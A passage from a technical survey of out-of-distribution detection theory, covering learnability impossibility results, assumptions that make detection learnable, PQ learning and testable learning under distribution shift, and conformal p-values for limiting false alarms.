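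The same distances differ little between the two hospitals. Among correct answers, the median ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 for the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 for the second, depending on $k$. Pizzochero and Ratti interpret this as a sign that most correct answers rely on familiar patterns. They report similarly low scores for ESM-2, a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences, on 300 proteins whose database entries are five years newer than its training data. But the distances are computed from the network's own features. If those features don't capture a difference in staining, two differently stained slides will be close together even if the difference matters. A low score can therefore mean either that an input contains nothing new or that the features omit what is new.

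## Proofs about recognising new inputs from training samples alone

An experiment with a single network cannot show that detection is impossible, because another network's features might capture what is new about an input even if the first network's features omit it. A proof can cover every detector, whatever features it uses. Since 2022, several groups have studied whether any algorithm could learn to separate ID from OOD inputs given only ID samples. No algorithm can, unless it starts with some information about where OOD inputs may lie. Most of the theory concerns how much of that information is enough.

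### The learning problem

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a problem in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples an algorithm needs. A *domain* is a pair of distributions, $D_{in}$ for ID inputs and $D_{out}$ for OOD inputs. The learner (the training algorithm) is given the set of possible domains, but not which one is real. Its training samples all come from $D_{in}$. At test time, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from $D_{out}$ and the rest from $D_{in}$.

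The learner outputs a rule $h$ that accepts an input ($h(x) = 1$) or rejects it ($h(x) = 0$). The rule's *risk* is the share of test inputs it gets wrong:

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{in}(h(x) = 0) + \alpha\,P_{out}(h(x) = 1)$$

Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri use this risk in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. (They print the underlying loss as 1 when prediction and truth are equal, which must be a misprint for "not equal", since otherwise a perfect detector would have the highest possible risk.) Fang and colleagues also count an error when an ID input gets the wrong class.

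In the sixteen-image example, let the six-image source be ID, let the OOD source pick evenly among the other ten images, and let $\alpha$ be 0.2. A rule that accepts only the three training images rejects half of the ID inputs and accepts no OOD inputs, so its risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Accepting everything is better, with a risk of 0.2. In general, accepting everything has risk $\alpha$ and rejecting everything has risk $1-\alpha$, so learning is worthwhile only if the learned rule has a lower risk than both.

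Detection is *uniformly learnable* if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a number $N(\varepsilon, \delta)$ such that, for every domain in the collection, that many samples bring the risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with probability at least $1-\delta$. Fang and colleagues use an equivalent requirement. Garov and Chaudhuri add a weaker one, *non-uniform learnability*, in which the number of samples the algorithm takes can depend on the data. The algorithm must eventually stop sampling, but some domains may take far more samples than others, with no upper limit across the collection.

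### When the two sources overlap

The ID samples contain no trace of $\alpha$, so the rule that a learner derives from them cannot depend on it either. If $\alpha$ is unknown, the learner's expected risk is therefore a weighted average of a fixed ID error and a fixed OOD error, which is a straight line when plotted against $\alpha$. For the learner to approach the best possible risk at every $\alpha$, the best possible risk must also be a straight line:

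$$\inf_h R(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{out}(h)$$

Here $R_{in}$ and $R_{out}$ are the error rates on ID and OOD inputs, and "inf" means the lowest value that any available rule can approach. Fang and colleagues found this condition by plotting the risk of a standard detector, trained on 15,000 to 25,000 samples, alongside the best possible risk. When the two sources overlapped, the curve for the best possible risk had a kink, so the detector's straight line could not match it.

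The sixteen images show where the kink comes from. Suppose again that the six-image source is ID, but that the OOD source now draws from all sixteen. Rejecting the other ten images adds no risk. Accepting the six lets through 6/16 of the OOD inputs, for a risk of $3\alpha/8$, while rejecting them gives a risk of $1-\alpha$. Accepting is better up to $\alpha = 8/11$ and rejecting is better beyond it. The learner can't determine whether $\alpha$ is above or below 8/11 from ID data alone, however much it has.

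Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if a collection contains an overlapping pair like this and the available rules can reduce each kind of error to zero separately. The collection of all possible domains contains many such pairs, so detection is not learnable there for any family of rules that can split the inputs in at least two ways.

This result depends on $\alpha$ being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a learner with the right $\alpha$ can sometimes succeed despite overlap, as it could here. But if a perfect rule exists for every domain, knowing $\alpha$ doesn't change what is learnable, because a low enough combined risk forces both errors to be low.

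*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, shows that using AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$, isn't enough to avoid the problem. A detection score puts all inputs in one fixed order. If one possible OOD source overlaps one part of the ID region and another source overlaps a different part, the best order for the first is generally not the best for the second.

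### Separate sources and finite input spaces

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the supports of the two distributions are disjoint, so that no input could have come from both. Their theorem uses the *VC dimension*, which measures a family's flexibility by the size of the largest set of points that the family can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but in OOD detection with disjoint supports it prevents learnability whenever the family can reject any given point and there is no limit to how many points a single rule may accept.

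In a fully connected network, every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Some size of such a network makes detection learnable for all domains with disjoint supports if and only if the input space is finite. The same holds for detectors that threshold the maximum softmax probability.

Digital images do form a finite space, so they satisfy this condition, but only in a technical sense. Under AUROC, Fang and colleagues show that learning fails whenever the number of possible inputs is at least

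$$(28d + 14)\log(14d + 7)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the comparisons the family can make between two inputs. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ would have to be a number with more than 7,000 digits. Under the risk defined above, with a single ID class, the family must contain every possible acceptance region except perhaps the empty one.

Finite spaces are learnable in this sense because a learner can eventually memorise them. If it accepts only the images it has seen, its OOD error is zero, and its ID error falls as it sees more of the source's images. But if the source draws uniformly from a million images, this learner still rejects about 95% of ID inputs after 50,000 samples.

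### Why only the samples are safe

Fang and colleagues' proof for disjoint supports relies on the rules having limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri removed that limit, let the learner draw any number of samples, and still found detection impossible.

If an ID source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and we draw 50,000 samples from it, any unseen point $x$ in the interval is still an ID input. But in another domain, the ID source is the same except that it never produces anything within a gap of width one billionth around $x$, and the OOD source always produces $x$. The supports are disjoint, as the assumption requires. All 50,000 samples from the uniform source miss the gap with probability 0.99995, so the two domains produce practically the same training sets.

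If the learner accepts $x$, it accepts every OOD input in the second domain. To be safe, it must reject $x$ and, by the same reasoning, every other unseen point, so it can accept only the 50,000 samples. A finite set of points has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the safe rule rejects essentially every new ID input.

Accepting unseen points at random doesn't help. Suppose that, averaged over the interval, the learner accepts an unseen point with probability $q$. It then rejects a share $1-q$ of ID inputs. At least one point has a chance of $q$ or more of being accepted, and the OOD source may sit exactly there, behind a gap too narrow to notice. In that domain the risk is at least

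$$(1-\alpha)(1-q) + \alpha q$$

up to an error that vanishes as the gap narrows. Whatever the value of $q$, this is never below the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, which is what a learner achieves by ignoring the samples and accepting or rejecting everything. Garov and Chaudhuri's published bound is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is weaker because they bound the two errors separately. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs it is 25%, whereas adding the errors together gives 50%.

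*GradPCA* (2025), a paper that proposes a detection method, contains a shorter argument of this kind. If a detector flags the region $A$ and half of the inputs are OOD, its error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P_{in}(A) - P_{out}(A)\big)$$

If an OOD source never lands in $A$, this is at least one half, which is no better than tossing a coin. *GradPCA* therefore recommends defining OOD by the ID support alone, on the grounds that the choice of OOD distribution does not affect what a classifier predicts for a given input. This removes the unknown OOD source from the definition, but the ID support is also unknown, and Garov and Chaudhuri's argument still applies if that support has an unnoticed gap.

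### No free lunch

A *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that no method can do well on all problems. Garov and Chaudhuri prove one for OOD detection, using a version of VC dimension for collections of domains. A collection *shatters* a set of points if, for every split of the points into two parts, it includes a domain whose ID support contains one part and whose OOD support contains the other. If a collection shatters arbitrarily large sets and places no restriction on how probability is spread within the supports, detection isn't uniformly learnable.

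The proof is a counting argument. For a learner that draws 100 samples, take 300 shattered points and spread the ID probability equally over 200 of them and the OOD probability over the other 100. The samples include at most 100 of the ID points, so at least 100 ID points and all 100 OOD points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If it accepts the unseen points, it accepts every OOD input, and if it rejects them, it rejects at least half of the ID inputs. Its worst-case risk is therefore at least the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$. The same argument applies to a learner that draws a million samples, using three million points.

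Finite VC dimension is also sufficient in ordinary learning, but not here. Suppose that ID inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with one number missing, and that the OOD source always produces the missing number. This collection cannot shatter even two points, because at most one of them could be OOD. Yet after 499 samples, more than half of the numbers are still unseen, and any of them could be the missing one. For any fixed sample size, the range can be made too large, so a collection with all such ranges isn't uniformly learnable.

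Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar construction on a continuous interval to disprove a conjecture they attribute to Fang and colleagues. As they state it, detection is learnable if the rules have finite VC dimension and some rule is near-perfect for each domain. In their counterexample, each rule accepts the whole interval from 0 to 1 except one point. This family of rules has VC dimension 1, but a learner can never tell from the samples which point to exclude.

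### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

A learner with more information about the possible domains can accept more than the samples. Garov and Chaudhuri's *Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure* takes a set of samples $S$ and considers every domain that could have produced them. It accepts an input only if none of those domains has it in its OOD support:

$$B(S) = \bigcap_{D \,:\, S \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(D_{in})} \mathrm{supp}(D_{out})^c$$

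Here $\mathrm{supp}(D_{out})^c$ is everything outside the OOD support, and $\bigcap$ denotes the set of points common to all these regions. This set is the largest region that is safe in every domain consistent with the samples.

For the samples 0, 1, 2 and 6 on a line, the procedure produces several of the regions from the previous section, depending on the assumption.

| Assumption about the domain | Region accepted | 4 | 6.5 |
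|---|---|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | 0, 1, 2 and 6 only | rejects | rejects |
| OOD inputs are more than 1 away from the ID support | −1 to 3 and 5 to 7 | rejects | accepts |
| The supports are disjoint and the ID support is convex | 0 to 6 | accepts | rejects |
| The ID support is convex and OOD inputs are more than 1 away from it | −1 to 7 | accepts | accepts |

With a minimum distance of 1 between ID and OOD inputs, the procedure accepts 6.5 because no OOD input can be that close to the sample at 6. It rejects 4 because the ID source might produce only the four numbers seen in training, and the OOD source might produce 4. Assuming convexity instead reverses both decisions. An ID support that contains 2 and 6 must contain everything between them, including 4, but it may end at 6, so the OOD source might produce 6.5.

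The guarantee of zero OOD risk holds only if the real domain is in the collection. If OOD inputs come within 0.4 of the ID support, the procedure that uses a distance of 1 may wrongly accept 6.5, and the ID samples would look the same either way.

Learning theorists had for decades studied a closely related problem, learning from positive examples only. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) make the connection to OOD detection explicit in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. They define the *closure* of a sample as the set of points that belong to every candidate region containing the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts exactly these points if everything outside the true region counts as OOD. When the candidate regions are half-spaces (everything on one side of a plane), the closure is the convex hull of the sample.

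A learner that may output the closure itself can succeed with one sample size for all cases if and only if the intersections of finitely many candidate regions have finite VC dimension. Half-lines meet this condition because their intersections are intervals. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle.

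The closure may not be one of the candidate regions, which matters if the learner has to output one of them. Suppose the true set is {1}, {2}, or {1, 2, *i*} for some larger number *i*, and the samples contain many 1s and 2s and nothing else. The safe answer is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate. Ben-David and colleagues show that the learner can output {1, 2, *i*} with *i* chosen at random from a long range, so it has only a tiny chance of accepting any particular wrong number. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that, for some other families, the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a learner without randomness can succeed. The paper's example needs an input space far larger than the set of whole numbers, so the result doesn't apply to digital inputs.

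### What each assumption adds

Garov and Chaudhuri work out what is learnable under several assumptions.

| Assumption about every domain | Sample size may depend on the domain (non-uniform) | One sample size for all domains (uniform) |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Supports more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Learnable, with balls around the samples | Learnable if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
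| Disjoint supports, and an ID or OOD density that changes gradually | Learnable, with a variant of the procedure | Learnable if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID distribution with a density | Learnable, with the convex hull | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

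The distance $\tau$ supplies a scale, which samples alone do not. It also presupposes a way to measure distance. When there is no limit on the diameter, the no-free-lunch theorem still rules out a single sample size, because points spaced $2\tau$ apart can be divided between ID and OOD in any way, and there is room for any number of them. A known diameter removes this obstacle, but the price can be steep. Garov and Chaudhuri cover the possible ID region with small cubes, each narrow enough that one sample inside it makes the whole cube safe. If the diameter is at most $R$, the number of cubes in $d$ dimensions is less than

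$$M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,R}{\tau}\right)^d$$

and about $(M/\varepsilon)\ln(M/\delta)$ samples are enough. With $R = 10\tau$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 155,000 samples in two dimensions and $10^{21}$ in ten. These are upper limits, and data concentrated in a small part of the region would need far fewer.

A density that changes gradually can replace the minimum distance. The technical condition is *Hölder continuity*:

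$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\|x-y\|^{\gamma}$$

If the OOD density satisfies the condition and the supports are disjoint, the density is zero at every training sample and can rise only slowly with distance from it. With $C = \gamma = 1$ on a line, the interval within 0.1 of a sample contains at most 1% of the OOD probability. Accepting such an interval around each of 0, 1, 2 and 6 therefore means wrongly accepting at most 4% of OOD inputs. If the ID density satisfies the condition instead, it must be low near any OOD input, so the learner can accept the regions where samples are dense. In either case, someone has to supply $C$ and $\gamma$. They can't be determined from the samples, because a narrow enough dip in the density, such as the gap a billionth wide, is undetectable in them.

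Convexity adds the claim that any average of ID inputs is also ID. On a line this works well, since a new sample falls outside the range of the first $n$ with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, whatever the source. This bound is 40% after four samples and 1% after 199. In the plane, convexity can fail almost completely. Garov and Chaudhuri describe an ID source that puts nearly all its probability on the edge of a disc and the rest inside. As with the circle in the previous section, the convex hull of any finite sample misses nearly the whole edge.

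Requiring the ID distribution to have a density prevents this, because probability can then no longer be concentrated on an infinitely thin edge. But it can still be concentrated in a very thin band, and thinner bands require more samples for the hull, so no single sample size is always enough. Even if convexity held for images, it would help little, because nearly all new images fall outside the hull.

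Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. One assumes that an even mixture of the ID and OOD sources covers the whole input space with a density between $1/b$ and $b$, relative to some fixed measure of volume. Detection is then learnable if a perfect rule exists for every domain and the family of rules isn't too flexible. This works because every region without ID inputs must contain OOD inputs, and no small region can contain many of them. A learner can then pick the rule that accepts all the samples and the smallest volume of inputs overall. Its OOD error is at most $b^2$ times its ID error, which falls with more samples.

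A penalty on accepted volume, like the one proposed in *Open-Category Classification*, works in this setting. But the setting describes images poorly, because photographs occupy so little of pixel space that an OOD source of photographs would require an extremely large $b$.

Another positive result assumes that the ID source is one of a finite list of candidates. In a bounded input space, detection is then learnable if and only if each candidate has a single rule that is nearly optimal both for its ID inputs and for every OOD source that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues argue that this assumption matches practice, because researchers have only a finite number of data sets. But a data set does not determine its distribution, as the sixteen images showed, and a list of exact candidates already includes the boundaries the learner was supposed to find.

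### Worst cases and real data

These impossibility results seem to conflict with the decent scores that detectors achieve in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and that practical methods face average cases, whereas the proofs concern the worst case. In the proofs, an adversary may choose the domain after seeing how the learner works. An OOD source is unlikely to fall in one invisible gap in the ID support by chance, although someone trying to fool a detector might look for something similar.

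The theorems don't determine how common the bad domains are. A detector could fail on some domain in the collection and still work on nearly all those that arise. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying average risk for this reason, but an average requires weights, and ID samples don't show how probable each OOD source is. The existing proofs also count every accepted OOD input as a full error. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest counting some of these errors as less serious, since a classifier may still answer correctly on an OOD input far from any boundary between its classes.

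Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect one algorithm to work in all scenarios, but their theory supports particular detectors in some of them. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible risk as samples accumulate if ID and OOD inputs are at least some fixed distance apart, the input space is closed and bounded, and the ID classes are learnable. In practice, such a detector usually measures distance between a network's features, so the features must meet the distance condition. Two sources with disjoint supports in pixel space can overlap completely in feature space, and then no detector that uses only those features can separate them, even with unlimited ID samples.

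## Guarantees that need more than training samples

ID samples alone do not determine which unseen inputs to accept, so a detector needs either an assumption about where OOD inputs lie or other data. Researchers have proved guarantees for detectors that also receive labelled examples of wrong inputs, unlabelled inputs from deployment, or ID samples held out from training. These guarantees range from a verdict that is eventually correct, at an unknown time, to a limit on false alarms.

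### Labelled negative examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out about an unknown set from its members alone. The learner has a list of candidate sets, $L_1, L_2, \dots$, and an adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$. The adversary names members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually name every member. After each example, the learner guesses which candidate is $K$. It *identifies the set in the limit* if its guesses are right from some point on, though it need not know when it has reached that point.

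Suppose the candidates are all finite sets of whole numbers, plus the set of all whole numbers. The adversary names 1 again and again. Since $K$ might be {1}, a successful learner must eventually guess {1}. The adversary then repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. This sequence names every whole number, so $K$ is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner guesses a finite set infinitely often. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) states Gold's general result that no learner succeeds on a collection containing all finite sets and at least one infinite set.

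Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Each candidate $L_i$ needs a *tell-tale*, a finite subset $T_i$ such that no candidate containing $T_i$ lies strictly inside $L_i$. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can settle on $L_i$ without risking that the true set is a smaller candidate inside it. In Gold's collection, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because every finite subset is also a candidate. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that the learner also needs access to the tell-tales, and that the regular languages, a basic family of sets of strings, fail the condition.

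*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this to detection. Let $G$ be the set of outputs a system can produce. The detector receives examples from $K$, can query whether any given item belongs to $G$, and must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether $G$ contains anything outside $K$. False statements by language models motivated the work, but the theorem covers any countable collection of sets. Detection is possible if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit.

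A detector built from an identifier checks a growing list of items for any that are in $G$ but not in the identifier's current guess for $K$. To turn a detector into an identifier, Karbasi and colleagues run it on each candidate for $K$ as if that candidate were the system's output. The identifier picks the earliest candidate that contains every example so far and passes the detector. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack some member of $K$, and the detector rules out those that contain anything outside $K$.

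(Karbasi and colleagues present the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as a collection where detection is impossible. This is a slip, since the greatest common divisor of the examples identifies the set, but their theorems do not depend on it.)

In Gold's collection, the adversary's trick also works against a detector. Let $G$ be all the numbers. A detector that has seen only 1s must eventually report errors, because $K$ may be {1}. The adversary then adds 2, waits for the next report of errors, adds 3, and so on forever. If $K$ is all the numbers, $G$ contains no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often. If $G$ is finite, the detector can report errors until every member of $G$ has appeared among the examples. This strategy always works in a finite input space, but it is the same as the memorising learner's and just as slow.

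Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled negatives make detection possible for every countable collection. Suppose the adversary must go through every possible item and label it as inside or outside $K$. A simple strategy then works, using only the items labelled "outside". It reports errors as soon as one of them belongs to $G$, and otherwise reports none. If $K$ is the numbers from 1 to 10 and $G$ is all numbers, it reports errors at the first number above 10.

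A report of errors is conclusive under this strategy, but a report of no errors is always provisional, and the first negative example that reveals an error may take arbitrarily long to appear. The theorem also assumes that every wrong item eventually appears with its label. Outlier exposure trains detectors on only a sample of OOD images, which falls far short of that coverage. If the OOD inputs in use come from the same source as the labelled negatives, detection becomes ordinary classification, with its usual guarantees. Otherwise, training on labelled images of foxes may not help a detector recognise images of sofas as OOD.

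*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a relaxed goal in which the learner outputs a short list of candidates and succeeds if the true set is on it. For Gold's collection, a list containing the set of numbers seen so far and the set of all numbers is enough. But every unseen number is in the second set but not the first, so the list doesn't help a detector.

### Unlabelled test inputs

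A system in use receives new inputs even if nobody labels them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019. A single COVID-19 scan might look normal, but a dense group of similar scans would be suspicious.

Their learner gets $n$ labelled training examples from a source $P$ and $n$ unlabelled test inputs from any other source $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a region $S$ in which to use it, and abstains everywhere else. They call this *PQ learning*. It assumes that a single rule, from a known family of VC dimension $d$, gives the correct labels for both sources. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm, Rejectron, achieves

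$$P_Q(h(x) \text{ is wrong and } x \in S) \le 2\epsilon^*, \qquad P_P(x \notin S) \le \epsilon^*$$

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}$$

Rejectron first trains $h$ in the ordinary way. It then searches the family for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. The correct rule is in the family, so the search cannot end while $h$ is still wrong on more than that fraction. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Since Rejectron never rejects a training example, it seldom rejects new inputs from the same source.

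Whether Rejectron accepts an input can depend on how many other test inputs land nearby. Suppose the samples 0, 1, 2 and 6 on a line are all normal, abnormal inputs, if any, fill a single interval, and the classifier $h$ calls everything normal. If 30 of 100 test inputs land near 4, an abnormal interval from 3 to 5 would fit the training data and make $h$ wrong on 30% of the test inputs. With $\epsilon$ at 10%, Rejectron therefore abstains there. If only one test input lands near 4 and the rest coincide with training samples, Rejectron accepts it, at the risk of one error in 100.

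This guarantee limits wrong answers, but it doesn't require the learner to recognise every OOD input or limit how many test inputs the learner rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share of test inputs rejected is at most the rejection rate on $P$ plus the *total variation distance* between the two sources. That distance is 1 when the sources don't overlap, so the learner may then reject everything.

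For intervals, which have VC dimension 2, 50,000 training examples and as many test inputs give an $\epsilon^*$ of 6.2% at $\delta = 0.05$. The learner then wrongly labels at most 12.3% of test inputs. For a family of VC dimension 1,000, the formula gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing, and image classifiers are usually far more flexible than that. A better algorithm could not make these guarantees improve much faster with more data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, halving the combined error and rejection rate takes about four times as much data, whereas roughly twice as much is enough when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. If even the best rule in the family may err on 2% of inputs from each of $P$ and $Q$, no algorithm can guarantee that both the error rate on $Q$ and the rejection rate on $P$ stay below 5%.

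According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), this guarantee provably requires the unlabelled test inputs. Without them, an adversary can find one mistake that the classifier accepts and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on handwritten letters. Half of the test set was near-copies of a few misclassified images, 3,000 for each of eight letters, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that decides when to abstain without looking at the test set, failed on these copies. A simplified form of their method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained on inputs that clearly belonged to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it had low error and rejected few ordinary letters. When capital letters replaced the copies, SelectiveNet also did very well, with an error rate below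 1%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner reject the whole test source instead of individual inputs. The learner must accept if the test inputs have exactly the same distribution as the training inputs, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the test source. Each condition may fail with a small probability. A learner can meet both conditions even if it rejects after the slightest harmless change in the input distribution.

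Checking directly whether two distributions are the same can take a number of samples exponential in the number of input coordinates, $D$. Klivans and colleagues therefore compare only averages of products of up to $k$ coordinates. If any average differs too much between the test and training sources, the learner rejects the test source. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works if the correct rule lies between two polynomials of that degree whose average squared gap is small. The computation required grows quickly with $k$. At $k = 4$, colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have about 3.7 trillion averages to compare.

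Another of their methods looks for the region where rules that nearly fit the training data disagree, and accepts if few test inputs land in it. This resembles Rejectron's search. Combining this method with comparing averages handles half-spaces much faster than comparing averages alone, provided some half-space labels everything correctly.

The efficient algorithms assume a known, well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, but nothing about the test distribution. Without that assumption, even simple families of rules can be hard to learn. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that when the training distribution can be anything, PQ learning is equivalent to *reliable learning*, an older model in which a learner may abstain but must almost never be wrong. For rules of the form "A and B and not C", PQ learning is then at least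 as hard as a long-standing open problem that most researchers consider intractable.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for PQ learning when the training distribution is known. Among inputs that the classifier gives the same label, the algorithm looks for a polynomial that takes large values much more often on test inputs than on training inputs. It discards the inputs where the polynomial is largest, then repeats. Each step removes a much larger share of the test source than of the training source.

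| Family of rules | Training distribution | What the learner may reject | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces, one of them perfect | Gaussian | The whole batch | $D^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Half-spaces, none perfect | Gaussian | The whole batch | $D^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Random bits | The whole batch | $D^{O(\log (s/\epsilon))}$ |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | The whole batch | At least $2^{\Omega(D)}$ |
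| "Or" of several "and" rules, size $s$ | Random bits | Single inputs | $D^{O(\log^2 s)}$, for fixed error and rejection rates |

$O$ marks an upper limit and $\Omega$ a lower limit, up to constant factors, and a tilde hides logarithmic factors. The last row is from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and the other rows are from Klivans and colleagues. The best earlier time for the last row was $D^{\tilde O(\sqrt{s})}$. Ordinary learning of convex sets takes time of about $2^{\sqrt D}$, so certifying performance on an unknown test source adds a lot of time. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends testable learning to neural networks, with a polynomial-time algorithm for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

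When no rule in the family is perfect, these guarantees include a term that the learner cannot measure. This is the *joint error*, the smallest total error that a single rule $f$ can achieve on both sources:

$$\lambda = \min_f \big( \mathrm{err}_{train}(f) + \mathrm{err}_{test}(f) \big)$$

If the law changes which images are illegal, new images may look just like the old ones and pass every test on unlabelled inputs. The joint error $\lambda$ would rise, but nobody could detect this without test labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the dependence on $\lambda$.

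Part of the bound is avoidable, however. The standard guarantee limits test error to $\lambda$ plus the best training error, plus $\epsilon$. If nothing has shifted and the best rule errs on 5% of inputs, $\lambda$ is 10% and the limit is about 15%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers the limit to $\lambda + \epsilon$, or about 10% in this example. It does so by requiring the classifier to disagree with each rule in the family on test inputs at most $\epsilon$ more often than that rule errs on the training data. This requirement can be checked without test labels.

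### Held-out ID samples

A limit on false alarms requires much less computation. It uses a *calibration set* of $n$ ID samples kept out of training, and any detection score. Let $k$ be the number of calibration samples that score at least as novel as the new input. The *conformal p-value* of the new input is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

If the new input is ID, it and the calibration samples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. The p-value is at most $j/(n+1)$ exactly when the new input is among the $j$ most novel, which has probability $j/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the p-value. Hence, for any $t$ between 0 and 1,

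$$P(p \le t) \le t$$

With $n = 99$ and $k = 4$, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A detector that flags inputs with p-values up to 0.05 raises false alarms on at most 5% of ID inputs, averaged over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99, the rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

The guarantee does not ensure that OOD inputs are detected. A score drawn at random satisfies it and flags 5% of ID and OOD inputs alike. The sixteen images illustrate both this limitation and the need for held-out samples. As before, the six-image source is ID, and an image's score is the number of pixels in which it differs from its nearest training image. Half of ID images score 0 and half score 1.

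| Score of the new image | p-value, with 49 held-out samples scoring 0 and 50 scoring 1 | p-value, with 99 copies of training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With held-out samples, a threshold of 0.05 catches only three of the ten OOD images, the ones that score 2. With copies of the training images, the same threshold catches all ten but also flags half of all ID images.

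Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is correct. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches them all, a 5% false-alarm rate adds 495 false alarms, or 83% of everything flagged. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. For $m$ inputs and a limit $\alpha$, it flags every input with a p-value up to $t$, where $t$ is the largest threshold at which $mt$ is no more than $\alpha$ times the number of inputs flagged. With 1,000 inputs, a 10% limit and 99 calibration samples, it flags either at least 100 inputs or none, because no p-value can be below 0.01. With 9,999 calibration samples, it could flag a single input.

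Some inputs are novel only in context. A count of rented bicycles might be normal at 8:00 and very strange at 3:00. A *localised* p-value therefore gives more weight to calibration samples from similar contexts, which reduces the effective sample size. If 99 samples are spread evenly over 24 hours, each hour has about four, and a p-value based on those alone can't fall below 0.2.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, use the unlabelled test inputs to make up for the shortage. They estimate how scores are distributed in each context from the calibration and test inputs together, using weights to correct for novelties among the test inputs. They convert each score to its estimated rank within its own context and compute an ordinary p-value from these ranks. Because the method treats the calibration samples and the new input alike, the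 p-value remains valid even if the estimate is poor, though the method may then detect fewer novelties. Their limit on the share of false alarms also requires contexts to have the same distribution in calibration and use. A test set collected mostly at night would violate this condition, although Wu and colleagues report that the limit held under some such shifts in their experiments.

### Detectors that update their own reference data

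Conditions change after deployment, so some detectors keep adding unlabelled inputs to their reference data. For example, a detector may keep a memory of OOD examples, add a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs that look most novel, and score later inputs partly by their similarity to that memory. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector still adds the same share, so ID inputs enter the memory. Later ID inputs similar to these then look more novel and are more likely to be added too.

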